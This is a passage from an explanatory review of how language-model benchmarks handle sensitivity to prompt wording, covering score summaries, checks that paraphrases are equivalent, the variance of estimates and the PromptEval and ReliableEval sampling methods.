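The oldest of the four models, davinci, had the largest advantage, 21 points on average. OpenAI released it in 2020, before LMentry existed, so the advantage cannot come from recognizing the benchmark's wordings from training. Perhaps LMentry's designers wrote better instructions than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, at least for a model that continues a text and has had no instruction tuning.

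### Maximum, average and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues propose several ways to summarise a model's scores over many wordings. Let n be the number of wordings and ε(i) the model's score under wording i.

Maximum performance: MaxP = the highest ε(i)

Average performance: AvgP = (ε(1) + … + ε(n)) / n

Saturation: Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

Combined performance score: CPS = Sat × MaxP

Saturation is high when the model's average is close to its best. The invented models A and B from the first section give these values:

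| | MaxP | AvgP | Sat | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 | 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.657 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 |

A wins on the maximum, and B wins on the average and the combined score. Each measure is meant for a different user. The maximum is for someone who builds one application around a fixed instruction and can look for the wording that suits the model. The average is for companies that develop language models, and the researchers think these companies should report it as standard practice. The combined score is for choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, such as a chatbot, where the model has to do well with its best wording and also perform reliably however people phrase their requests.

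The choice of measure greatly affected how real models scored. In LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest maximum among the 16 open models, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores come to about 0.32 and 0.30. Across LMentry, models built on LLaMA did about as well as the T5 family on the maximum but tended to score lower on the average, because they failed almost completely on many of the paraphrases.

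Saturation measures the drop from the best score to the average in points, not as a share of the best score. A model that falls from a maximum of 0.30 to an average of 0.10 has lost two thirds of its performance but has a saturation of 0.80, better than A's 0.73. The combined score, MaxP × (1 − MaxP + AvgP), can also fall as the maximum rises. For a fixed average, it is greatest when the maximum is (1 + AvgP) / 2, which is 0.815 for A's average of 0.63. A model with that average and maximum would get 0.664, slightly more than A, even though its best score is lower. The effect is small here, but it makes the combined score hard to interpret without the maximum and the average.

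At least one benchmark, *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025), has adopted the whole set of metrics. The paper tests six anonymous models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten Italian tasks, using six prompts for each multiple-choice task. On judging the sentiment of tweets, LLM-6 had the highest maximum, 72.2, while LLM-5 had the highest average, 61.9, and the highest combined score. LLM-4 came fourth on the maximum and last on the average.

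LLM-4's scores also show how much an average depends on the prompts. Its two lowest, 26.3 and 28.3, came from the two prompts that listed the options by letter and required a letter as the answer. The other four required the word for the sentiment, and with one of those it reached 63.1. The six prompts are not strict paraphrases, since they differ in the form of answer they require. When worked examples were added to the prompts, LLM-4's six scores all fell between 67.8 and 72.0, while LLM-3's stayed about as scattered as before. Magnini and colleagues also dropped any candidate prompt that none of their models handled well, which is sensible but raises the averages.

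### The best wording against the average wording

The two main measures reflect a disagreement about what a benchmark is for. The argument for using the best wording is that a low score under a bad instruction is weak evidence about the model's ability. If text-davinci-002 can name the rhyming word when a colon precedes the options, it can do the task, and its failure with a comma is due to how the instruction is written. Under the best wording that Mizrahi and colleagues found for each task, this model scored above 90 per cent on eight of the ten LMentry tasks. A firm that runs the same instruction a million times can justify the expense of searching for the right one.

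Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, make a similar case with newer models. They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 Mini, on seven sets of questions, comparing the HELM benchmark's fixed prompts with four alternatives. Using the best prompt for each model raised scores by an average of 6 percentage points. The gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini, which reasons before it answers, to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. The ranking changed on five of the seven sets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 under HELM's prompt but trailed it by 78.4 to 80.6 when each model had its best prompt.

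Most of that gain came from asking the model to reason step by step, not from wording. Putting HELM's own instruction into a new layout raised the average over all models and question sets only from 60.5 to 61.4, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2. Once these models, from 2024 and 2025, reasoned before answering, searching for better instructions and examples raised the average only to 66.3. The new layout alone changed some individual scores much more. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4 to 55.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0 to 77.3 on school mathematics.

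The argument for reporting the average is that most people do not search for the best wording. They type a request in their own words, and if it fails they may never find out that another phrasing would have worked. HELM's designers had a related reason for using simple, generic prompts. They wanted to steer development towards systems that do not need "model-specific incantations" (quoted by Aali and colleagues). A benchmark that reports only the score from the best wording gives developers no reason to fix a model that needs that wording to do well.

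The maximum is also easier to inflate. It can only rise as the tester tries more wordings, so a maximum over 6 prompts is not comparable with one over 200. Some of the rise is luck. Suppose 200 wordings are equally good, with a true score of 0.60, and a tester runs each on its own random sample of 100 items. The scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 by chance, and the highest would typically be around 0.73. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the winning wording on new items. Aali and colleagues warn that their own results could encourage developers to tune prompts for the leaderboard, and suggest reporting how much searching went into a score. Developers have a strong incentive to tune prompts, since *One prompt is not enough* found gains of up to 10 points from trying a small set of them, at practically no cost.

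The average score reflects what an ordinary user would get only if the paraphrases resemble what ordinary users write. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the paraphrases in this study when asked for instruction templates, and most people's requests are probably shorter, less tidy and full of context that a template lacks. The average is still the better default for a public table, because most readers have not tuned a prompt for each model. The table should also report the maximum score, as an estimate of what tuning could achieve, along with the number of wordings tried.

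### Leaving the invalid paraphrases in

Manual filtering is slow, so Mizrahi and colleagues checked whether it had been necessary. They ranked the models on each task once using every machine-written paraphrase and once using only the valid ones, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau.

| Average tau | MaxP | AvgP | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry | 0.963 | 0.978 | 0.948 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.966 |

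Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.963 means that only about two pairs changed order. The LMentry figures leave out one task, writing a sentence that ends with a given word, where the rankings changed more, mostly because of an error in LMentry's scoring script. The researchers conclude that using automatic paraphrases without checking them may be enough.

This is reassuring for rankings, because a garbled instruction tends to lower every model's score and therefore all the averages. It rarely affects the maximum, because a garbled wording is seldom a model's best, though a faulty paraphrase that asks for something easier could raise it. Suppose one wording in ten is so bad that every model scores 0 under it. A's average falls from 0.63 to 0.57 and B's from 0.75 to 0.68, so B still leads.

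The absolute scores are now wrong, though, because instructions that did not describe the task have lowered both averages by 10%. Measured instruction sensitivity is distorted even more. B scores 0.75 under every valid wording, so its standard deviation should be 0, but including the bad wordings raises it to 0.23. A's rises from 0.09 to 0.21, so B wrongly appears more sensitive than A. The researchers compared rankings by the maximum, the average and the combined score, but not by standard deviation, so their result does not show that unfiltered paraphrases are good enough for measuring sensitivity.

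## Checking that two wordings ask for the same thing: JudgeSense and other filters

Every benchmark that uses paraphrases assumes that the wordings ask for the same thing. If they do not, a model that changes its answer may be right both times, and counting the change as instability is a mistake.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions they gave to model judges. One version asks whether a chatbot's reply is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct paragraph is understandable without being easy, so a careful judge could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Across the five wordings of this question, chance-corrected agreement (kappa) averaged only 0.31 for five models, but some of that disagreement may have been correct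 behaviour.

Since the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, other researchers have tried to check for equivalence more directly.

### The twenty templates of JudgeSense

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often model judges change their verdicts when the instruction is reworded. The benchmark has 880 items from four datasets with human labels. Depending on the task, the judge decides whether a statement is factually correct, rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two replies. Each task has five instruction templates, which make ten possible pairs, and the judge sees each item under both templates of one pair. Two of the factuality templates read "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO".

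A program checks four properties of the templates:

- Both templates in a pair ask for the same set of answers.
- An answer never means opposite things in the two templates.
- Each template uses the vocabulary of its own task.
- The two templates are not near-duplicates.

All twenty templates pass. The researchers added the second check because of a mistake in an earlier version of JudgeSense, which they withdrew. One factuality template in that version asked whether a response contained errors, so NO meant the response was accurate. When this template was paired with another, a judge that understood both answered YES to one and NO to the other, and the benchmark recorded a contradiction. The researchers recognised the fault because these pairs produced nearly the same rate of disagreement in every judge, whereas instability that comes from the models should differ between them.

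Bellibatlu and colleagues admit that none of the four checks proves equivalence. No person or independent model scored the forty pairs for the current release. A model-based check approved every pair, but the researchers disregard it because the models used the code that generates the templates instead of evaluating the pairs as written.

JudgeSense prints all twenty templates so that readers can compare them, and most of the pairs look equivalent. The five coherence templates all name coherence and describe the ends of the scale in the same way. The preference templates are less closely matched, since the response to choose is the "better" one in one template, the one "of higher quality" in another and the "stronger" one in a third.

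Other differences remain. The search query starts 46.4 per cent of the way through the text in one relevance template and 9.0 per cent in another. Some pairs differ in reading difficulty by as much as 3.7 school grades on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which is based on word and sentence length. Either difference could make one wording harder than the other. The word "accurate" might also set a slightly different standard from "factually correct". Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that equivalence depends only on the pair of instructions, because the item's text is identical under both. But a small difference in the standard changes the verdict only on borderline items, so someone who compares two templates with an easy item in mind would probably not notice it.

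Two of the relevance templates also do not require a one-letter reply, so they are not strict paraphrases of the others. This may have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's results. The scoring program could not read 32.7 per cent of its relevance replies in one half of the comparison and 12.2 per cent in the other. Sonnet appeared very sensitive to wording on this task, but the researchers do not count the result as evidence that it is.

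### Why one pair per item can hide a faulty template

JudgeSense's results are a poor way to identify pairs of wordings that are not equivalent. Such a pair should produce more changed verdicts than the others, but harder items could have the same effect. The 250 factuality items are divided among ten pairs, with 25 items each. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on eight items under one pair and on two under another. The first pair may differ more in meaning, or its 25 statements may be harder to classify as true or false. No statement appears under both pairs, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

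Random assignment of items to pairs makes a very uneven split unlikely. With 25 items, though, moderate differences will still arise by chance, and adding judges does not remove them, since every judge sees the same 25. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore make no claims about which templates are more stable. Their main comparison is unaffected, because it compares two wordings of the same item. To compare the templates, they would have to run every item under all five, which takes five calls per item instead of two.

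The template pairs have to be assigned at random. In an earlier build, they rotated in step with the alternating true and false statements, so the pair revealed the correct answer.

### What rewording cost the judges

A judge may change its verdict even when nothing changes in the instruction. To allow for this, the researchers sent one template twice and compared two rates of agreement:

ΔJSS = agreement across two wordings − agreement on a repeat of the same wording

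The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating to 79.2 per cent of summaries across two wordings and to 99.8 per cent when given the same wording twice, so rewording lowered its consistency by 20.6 percentage points.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges averaged | Average ΔJSS, in points | Reliably beyond 2 points? |
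|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −18.1 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | −5.7 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | −4.5 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −3.4 | No |

The researchers tested 25 judges from eight developers, including several models released in 2026 but none from OpenAI. After seeing the first judge's results, they chose two points as the smallest loss worth caring about. The last column accounts for the tendency of models from one developer to behave alike, which matters because seven of the 25 come from Alibaba. If all 25 counted as independent, every task would pass. Model size made no consistent difference among the three Qwen3 models the researchers compared.

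Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers grouped the ratings into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one point. The coherence templates are so similar that a difference in meaning is unlikely to explain this loss, the largest in the table. When a judge's rating is borderline between 3 and 4, almost any change in the text could tip it either way.

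An unstable judge can still have a ΔJSS near zero. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating only 63.0 per cent of the time when the wording stayed the same, and 62.8 per cent when it changed. The researchers excluded from the averages any result where agreement with unchanged wording was below 90 per cent.

The results from Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most consistent judge, are some indirect evidence that the templates are equivalent. It gave the same verdict under both wordings on 97.6 per cent of the factuality items, and was 96 per cent accurate on that task. If many of the pairs asked for different things, a judge this accurate would probably have changed its verdict more often. This evidence covers only these items, most of which are presumably not borderline.

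### Placeholders, embeddings, model judges and people

Most designers try to remove faulty paraphrases before they run any models. The simplest filter is a program that checks the template's placeholders. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) had a model write ten paraphrases of each dialogue template for a set of travel questions, then used a pattern search to confirm that every placeholder was still there. A missing placeholder could, for example, remove the destination from a question about trains, and a human reader might overlook that. The search cannot detect other changes in meaning, so the researchers also read the paraphrases themselves.

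Another filter compares sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that embedding models produce from text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts resemble each other, and designers often discard paraphrases whose similarity to the original falls below a threshold. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, combined this filter with a model judge to check rewritten instructions for a simulated robot arm. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 candidates for 40 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each with the original, under strict rules about what had to stay the same.

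The two filters rejected 118 candidates: the model judge rejected 115 and the embedding threshold 3. One rejected candidate changed an instruction to place an object carefully into an instruction to drop it. Its similarity to the original was 0.93, presumably because nearly everything else in the sentence was the same.

The comparison puts embeddings at a slight disadvantage because the threshold was only 0.55. But a threshold strict enough to catch the "drop" example would have to be above 0.93, and the structural rewrites that the researchers kept had an average similarity of 0.86. Such a threshold would probably have removed most of those rewrites, which are the paraphrases that test a model hardest. Embeddings can detect a rewrite that changes the topic, but they are poor at detecting one changed verb.

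High similarity does not predict stable answers either. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the average similarity between prompts ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, but agreement between verdicts ranged from a kappa of 0.0 to 0.7. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11 and not statistically significant, though a strong correlation would have been hard to find in such a narrow range of similarities.

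The 115 rejections don't show how many faulty paraphrases the model judge missed. To find out, one member of the robot team read the 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, without knowing which style of rewrite each one was. They checked whether a robot that did exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. By that standard, 78 of the 240, or 32 per cent, changed the task, although the model judge had accepted them all. If the same rate held for all 1,882 accepted candidates, the judge would have caught only about one faulty rewrite in six. The true share is probably higher, because the team had deliberately picked paraphrases that differed a lot from one another.

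The human check has weaknesses too. It depends on one person, who knew the hypotheses and recorded no reasons. One rewrite that passed the filters says that the plate is where the bowl "needs to go" and never mentions picking the bowl up. It could count as a different task, depending on how literally one reads it. When Li and colleagues dropped the 78 doubtful pairs, every estimated loss in performance from rewording stayed within its original margin of error.

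*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models attend first to a living subject or to an object, used a more careful version of the model filter. The model that rewrote the questions had a list of details to keep, including all numbers and the order of the options. Two judges from different developers then separately checked the meaning, the constraints, whether the English was natural and whether the wording had really changed. Of 285 rewrites, 262 passed. The researchers read 50 and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, far below 32 per cent. Judges from two companies are also less likely to share a blind spot with the model that wrote the paraphrases than the judges in the robot study, where one company's models did both jobs.

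Human reviewers do not always agree on which prompts are equivalent. In *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025), which compares prompting methods on software tasks, pairs of researchers reviewed ten variations of each prompt and replaced any that either of them rejected. Requiring two approvals makes the filter stricter, but their average kappa was only 0.45, which suggests that a different pair would have kept a different set. The three annotators who checked the prompts of Subasic and colleagues agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.78. But their average rating for whether two prompts set the same task was 76 out of 100, so their high agreement does not show that the prompts were equivalent.

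Errors in this step can matter outside benchmarking. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. By picking a convenient model and prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. About a third of the prompts were generated paraphrases. Prompt choices explained very little of the overall risk of error compared with the task and the model, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the main result.

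Even a paraphrase that people accept as equivalent can change how they respond. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines for human annotators lowered their agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. In Subasic and colleagues' own test, ten freelancers given the reworded judge instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. The models averaged 0.40 according to the results table, but 0.24 according to the text. People were therefore not perfectly consistent, but they were much more consistent than the models.

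### Equivalent wordings that are not equally hard

Two wordings can ask for the same thing and still differ in difficulty. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, showed this with addition, where there is little doubt that the wordings are equivalent. They asked GPT-4 for ten ways of requesting a sum, dropped three that were ambiguous, and combined the other seven with 1,000 pairs of numbers. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, did best on average with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

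This matters most when a tester uses paraphrases to look for memorised items. A lower score on the reworded items may mean that the model had memorised the originals, or only that the new wording is harder. An easier wording can raise the score and hide memorisation. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this by training the model on some of the number pairs. For sums with 5, 6, 7 and 11 digits in total, the model scored higher on unseen pairs with at least one template than it did on trained pairs with another.

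Whether unequal difficulty is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers measuring instruction sensitivity want to include wordings that are harder for a model, as long as they ask for the same task. But if they want to attribute a lower score to template recognition or item memorisation, they first have to rule out that the new wording is harder.

The natural control for template recognition is a model that cannot have been trained on the published wording. Suppose the model under test scores 0.90 on the published wording and 0.75 on a paraphrase, while an older model, trained before the benchmark came out, scores 0.70 and 0.60. The older model's drop of 0.10 cannot come from familiarity with the benchmark, so only the remaining 0.05 of the tested model's drop is possible evidence of template recognition. Results for OpenAI's davinci show why this control is necessary. That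 model is older than LMentry but still did much better with LMentry's published wordings. One reference model is not enough, because the same wording can be harder for one model than for another, as with "excludes" and "lacks".

To test for item memorisation, the tester can write new items of the same difficulty and run old and new items under both wordings. In the addition task, the new items would use different numbers with the same digit counts. If the paraphrase lowers both scores equally, the wording is probably just harder. If it lowers only the score on the old items, memorisation is a better explanation.

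### A procedure for benchmark designers

1. List what every wording must preserve: the task, the standard for a correct answer, the permitted answers and their direction, the form of the reply, and the placeholders. Give the list to whoever or whatever writes the paraphrases.
2. Use a program to check the placeholders, the permitted answers and near-duplicates. Use embeddings only to remove paraphrases that are clearly off the subject.
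3. Ask a model from a different developer to compare each paraphrase with the original and name any difference. It should not see how the paraphrase was made.
4. Have two people review the paraphrases without knowing the hypotheses. They can read every template if there are only a few dozen, or a random sample from a larger pool. Add some deliberately faulty paraphrases to find out how many the reviewers miss, and publish the rejection rate and the agreement.
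5. Run at least some of the items under every wording, and run one wording twice.
6. Reread any pair of wordings that changes the answers of all models at about the same rate, including the strongest ones.
7. Before attributing a lower score to familiarity, compare it with the scores of older models or with scores on new items.

The procedure can find many faulty paraphrases, but it cannot prove that the remaining ones are equivalent. Reviewers may all overlook the same shift in the standard, particularly if it affects only borderline items. A wording that was no harder for the reference models may be harder for a new model. A stable score on five careful templates is also limited evidence about the many other ways people might phrase the request.

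## How many wordings are enough: PromptEval

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running it under a hundred wordings takes 1.4 million answers from each model. For *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) collected more than 250 million answers from a handful of small open models. This took about 5,000 hours on graphics processors, which they estimated would cost over $25,000 on a commercial cloud service. Most testers cannot spend that much, so they need to know how few wordings are enough and which questions to run under each.

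### The error that more items cannot remove

Suppose a tester draws k wordings and n items at random from large pools, and runs every item under every wording. The mean score then has this variance:

Var(mean) = W/k + I/n + R/(nk)

W is the variance between wordings, and I is the variance between items, some of which are harder than others. R combines the interaction, which is the extent to which a wording suits some items better than others, with residual variation, such as a model answering the same prompt differently on two occasions. The square root of the whole expression is the typical error of the mean.

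If the standard deviation between wordings is 5 points, W is 25. With one wording, the first term leaves an error of 5 points however many items the tester adds. With ten wordings, that error falls to √(25/10), or about 1.6 points. The table also uses invented standard deviations of 30 points for items and 35 for the rest, which are plausible for a model that gets about 70 per cent right.

| Design | Answers needed | Typical error of the mean, in points |
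|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 items | 100 | 6.8 |
| 1 wording, 1,000 items | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 wording, 10,000 items | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 wordings, 100 items | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 10 wordings, 1,000 items | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 100 wordings, 100 items | 10,000 | 3.1 |
| A new random wording for each of 1,000 items | 1,000 | 1.5 |

In the third row, a confidence interval that allows only for the choice of items would imply an error of about 0.5 points, a tenth of the true figure. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem in simulations. The more items a test had, the less often such intervals contained the true value.

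How much this matters depends on W, which can be small. In Messing's test on MMLU, accuracy under four wordings ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent. All the terms involving wording together made up 2.7 per cent of the variance, while differences between items made up about 80 per cent. It therefore made sense to spend the budget on items first. Once the pool of 200 items ran out, adding wordings roughly halved the error, while sending the same prompt three times wasted money.

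When two models are compared on the same items and wordings, the error from wording comes from wordings that suit one model better than the other, as "excludes" and "lacks" did. Only more wordings reduce that error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the equivalent point about model judges, that running more items does not help if a judge favours one system.

A small W can therefore be misleading. On a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, wording alone contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4 per cent.

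### Full crossing or a random wording for each item

The design in the last row of the table has the smallest error and uses only 1,000 answers. Giving every item its own wording averages the wording error over a thousand wordings instead of ten. This requires a very large pool of wordings, but a small pool also works fairly well. With ten wordings shared evenly among 1,000 items, the error is 2.2 points, lower than the 3.6 points from running 100 items under all ten.

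What the cheaper design gives up is nearly everything except the mean.

| Quantity | Every item under every wording | One random wording per item |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | Yes, at a higher price | Yes |
| Score of each wording | Yes, on the same items | Roughly, and on different items |
| Instruction sensitivity | Yes | Poorly |
| Which answers change with the wording | Yes | No |
| Interaction separate from chance | Only if the tester repeats runs | No |

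In the example with ten wordings and 1,000 items, each wording gets 100 items of its own. Its score then has a sampling error of about 4.6 points, nearly as large as the 5-point differences the tester wants to measure.

Full crossing does not make instruction sensitivity easy to measure either. On 100 shared items, the interaction and residual would raise the expected standard deviation from 5 points to about 6.1, unless the tester corrects for them. If wordings' scores follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is also typically off by about 24 per cent with ten wordings and 7 per cent with a hundred. Ten wordings may therefore be too few to show that one model is more sensitive than another, even if they are plenty for estimating a mean.

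### How PromptEval fills in the missing answers

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tried to estimate the results of testing every wording on every benchmark item, using close to the number of evaluations that a single wording needs. Their method, PromptEval, estimates the score of every wording in a given pool, and therefore the whole distribution of scores. They suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user with no such skill.

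PromptEval runs only a small share of the wording-item pairs. At each step, it picks one of the wordings with the fewest answers so far. It then picks one of the least-used items not yet run with that wording. All wordings end up with about the same number of answers, and so do all items.

It then fits an item-response model, a type of statistical model from educational testing. Normally such a model describes students answering exam questions. Here the wordings take the place of the students:

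P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

θᵢ measures how favourable wording i is for the language model, and βⱼ measures how hard item j is. A wording with θ = 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of a correct answer on an item with β = 0, and a 27 per cent chance on an item with β = 2. For a wording with θ = 0, the chances are 50 and 12 per cent. PromptEval chooses the values that make the observed answers most likely, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.

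The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every wording its own θ, which leaves many values to estimate from a few answers. The more advanced versions calculate θ from features of the text, either an embedding reduced to 25 numbers or counts of things like colons and line breaks. If templates with colons tend to do well, the model raises its estimate for another template with colons, even if there are few answers from that template.

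PromptEval scores a wording by combining actual results on the items that were run with predicted probabilities of a correct answer on the rest. Suppose a wording has been run on 10 of 100 items with 8 correct, and the predicted probabilities for the other 90 average 0.70. The estimated score is (8 + 90 × 0.70)/100 = 0.71.

### Budgets and errors on three benchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on benchmarks for which they had the full set of answers, so they could check its estimates. For BIG-bench Hard and LMentry, they reused the answers that Mizrahi and colleagues had collected. For MMLU, they ran 15 open models under 100 templates each. They gave PromptEval 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 answers per task. To measure the error, they sorted the true and estimated scores of all the wordings into two lists and averaged the gaps between scores at the same rank.

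On all three benchmarks, even the Rasch version generally had a much smaller error than averaging the observed answers for each wording. Versions that used features of the text did best overall, though the one using simple counts did poorly on LMentry. The researchers consider 200 answers enough to estimate the median accurately. That is 0.88 per cent of all the pairs in an average MMLU task and 1.15 per cent in BIG-bench Hard. The extremes of the distribution needed more answers, as did MMLU subjects with many questions. The researchers estimate that getting an accurate distribution takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary single-wording runs.

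PromptEval's advantage over plain averaging is less impressive than it sounds. Two hundred answers spread over 100 templates give two per template, so each template's average can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. LMentry has at least 226 wordings per task, so with 200 answers some wordings had none. Almost any method that shares information between wordings should do better than plain averaging under these conditions. When the researchers kept only a fifth of the wordings, PromptEval was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

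The MMLU templates also differ in separators, spacing and similar formatting, so the main MMLU result is not really about paraphrases. The results on the other two benchmarks are more relevant here because their templates do reword the instruction.

The template made little difference to scores averaged over all of MMLU, and Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first under every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models. Such a gap, like a maximum score, grows with the number of templates. The highest and lowest of 100 values from a bell curve are typically about five standard deviations apart, so a 10-point gap suggests a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

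PromptEval can be more useful when scores depend more on wording. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare four chat models using 100 versions of the judging instructions. The models' ranking changed under 36 per cent of the versions. PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores from about 2 per cent of the judgements.

PromptEval takes the pool of wordings as given. If the pool contains faulty paraphrases, or only tidy ones, it estimates the distribution for that pool.

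### Stable averages and changed answers

PromptEval's formula, θ minus β, assumes that the effects of wording and item add, with no term for a particular combination of the two. Under this assumption, a wording that is better than another on one item must be better on every item.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis mainly about training models to be less sensitive to wording, gives reasons to doubt this. It compares two gaps. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst wording's average over a whole dataset. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst score on a single item, averaged over items. The thesis defines the interaction share as

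interaction share = 1 − global gap / local gap

For example, suppose a model answers ten items under two wordings. It gets items 1 to 7 right under wording A, and items 1 to 5, 8 and 9 right under wording B. It scores 70 per cent under both, so the global gap is 0, but the results differ on four of the ten items, so the local gap is 0.4 and the interaction share is 100 per cent. If the model had got only items 1 to 5 right under B, both gaps would be 0.2 and the interaction share would be 0.

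The share averaged 54 per cent across 11 datasets and four small models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. It exceeded 70 per cent on ANLI, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, where it judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On HellaSwag it was only 15 per cent, because a few templates were bad for nearly all items. The average was lower for the larger model in each family, falling from 66 to 41 per cent for Qwen and from 57 to 53 per cent for Llama.

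Sadrieh describes the 54 per cent as the part of per-example variability that comes from the interaction of wording and example. But the figure is a share of best-to-worst gaps, so it cannot be used as a share of variance in the formula for the mean. It also includes chance, because if a model were unsure of an item and any small change in the text could tip the answer, the local gap would be large even if no wording suited that item in particular. The human-written templates can also require different answer words, so some of the interaction may come from the form of the answer.

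Still, it is common for rewording to change individual verdicts while barely changing overall accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Question, Different Answers* when they reworded the questions themselves. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3 per cent with the original questions and 52.7 per cent when they took the most frequent verdict across the rewordings, yet the verdict changed on 16.5 per cent of the questions. Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. Among the rest, about as many answers became right as became wrong.

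An average score that changes by no more than a point between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that a model treats them as the same instruction. To show that, a tester has to run the same items under both wordings and count the answers that change.

Interactions between wordings and items harm PromptEval's estimates more when they are systematic than when they are scattered. The formula predicts probabilities, so it treats scattered changes as chance. Over many items these largely cancel, and a wording's average can be accurate even when the predictions for single items are poor. But suppose a wording helps with short questions and hurts with long ones, and the two or three items it was tested on are all short. The model will estimate too high a θ for that wording and apply it to the long questions as well. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true distribution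 as the numbers of wordings and items grow, but the proof assumes that the additive formula is correct.

### Several prompt features at once

A prompt can vary in more than its instruction. In *DOVE*, Habba and colleagues combined 13 phrasings of the instruction with 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, and either no worked examples or five. This gives 6,552 versions of each of the 7,800 multiple-choice questions they used.

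Crossing the features makes it possible to isolate the effect of one by averaging over the others. Phrasing alone changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8 points. Varying all the features together produced far larger swings. The most extreme was on HellaSwag, where OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1 to 99 per cent. Wording is unlikely to be the main reason for this range, because one of the option orders always puts the correct option first, and a model biased towards the first option would score close to 100 per cent under that order.

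Habba and colleagues searched for good prompts using a limited number of answers. Choosing the best value of each prompt feature separately worked better than taking the best complete prompt seen so far. Additive effects may therefore be a reasonable assumption for the features of a prompt, even if they are a poor one for wordings and single items.

With thousands of versions available, a tester has to sample. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a recipe for how many to draw:

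1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest 1 percentage point and 90 per cent.
2. Run a cheap reference model under 100 random versions of the prompts.
3. Draw many smaller subsets of those 100 results, and find the smallest size at which the subsets' mean and variance nearly always fall within the margin of the full 100.
4. Test all the models on that number of random versions.

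If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the pool of versions is very large, estimating the mean to within a given margin takes roughly (1.645 × σ / margin)² versions. For a margin of 1 point, that is 3 versions if σ is 1 point and 68 if σ is 5.

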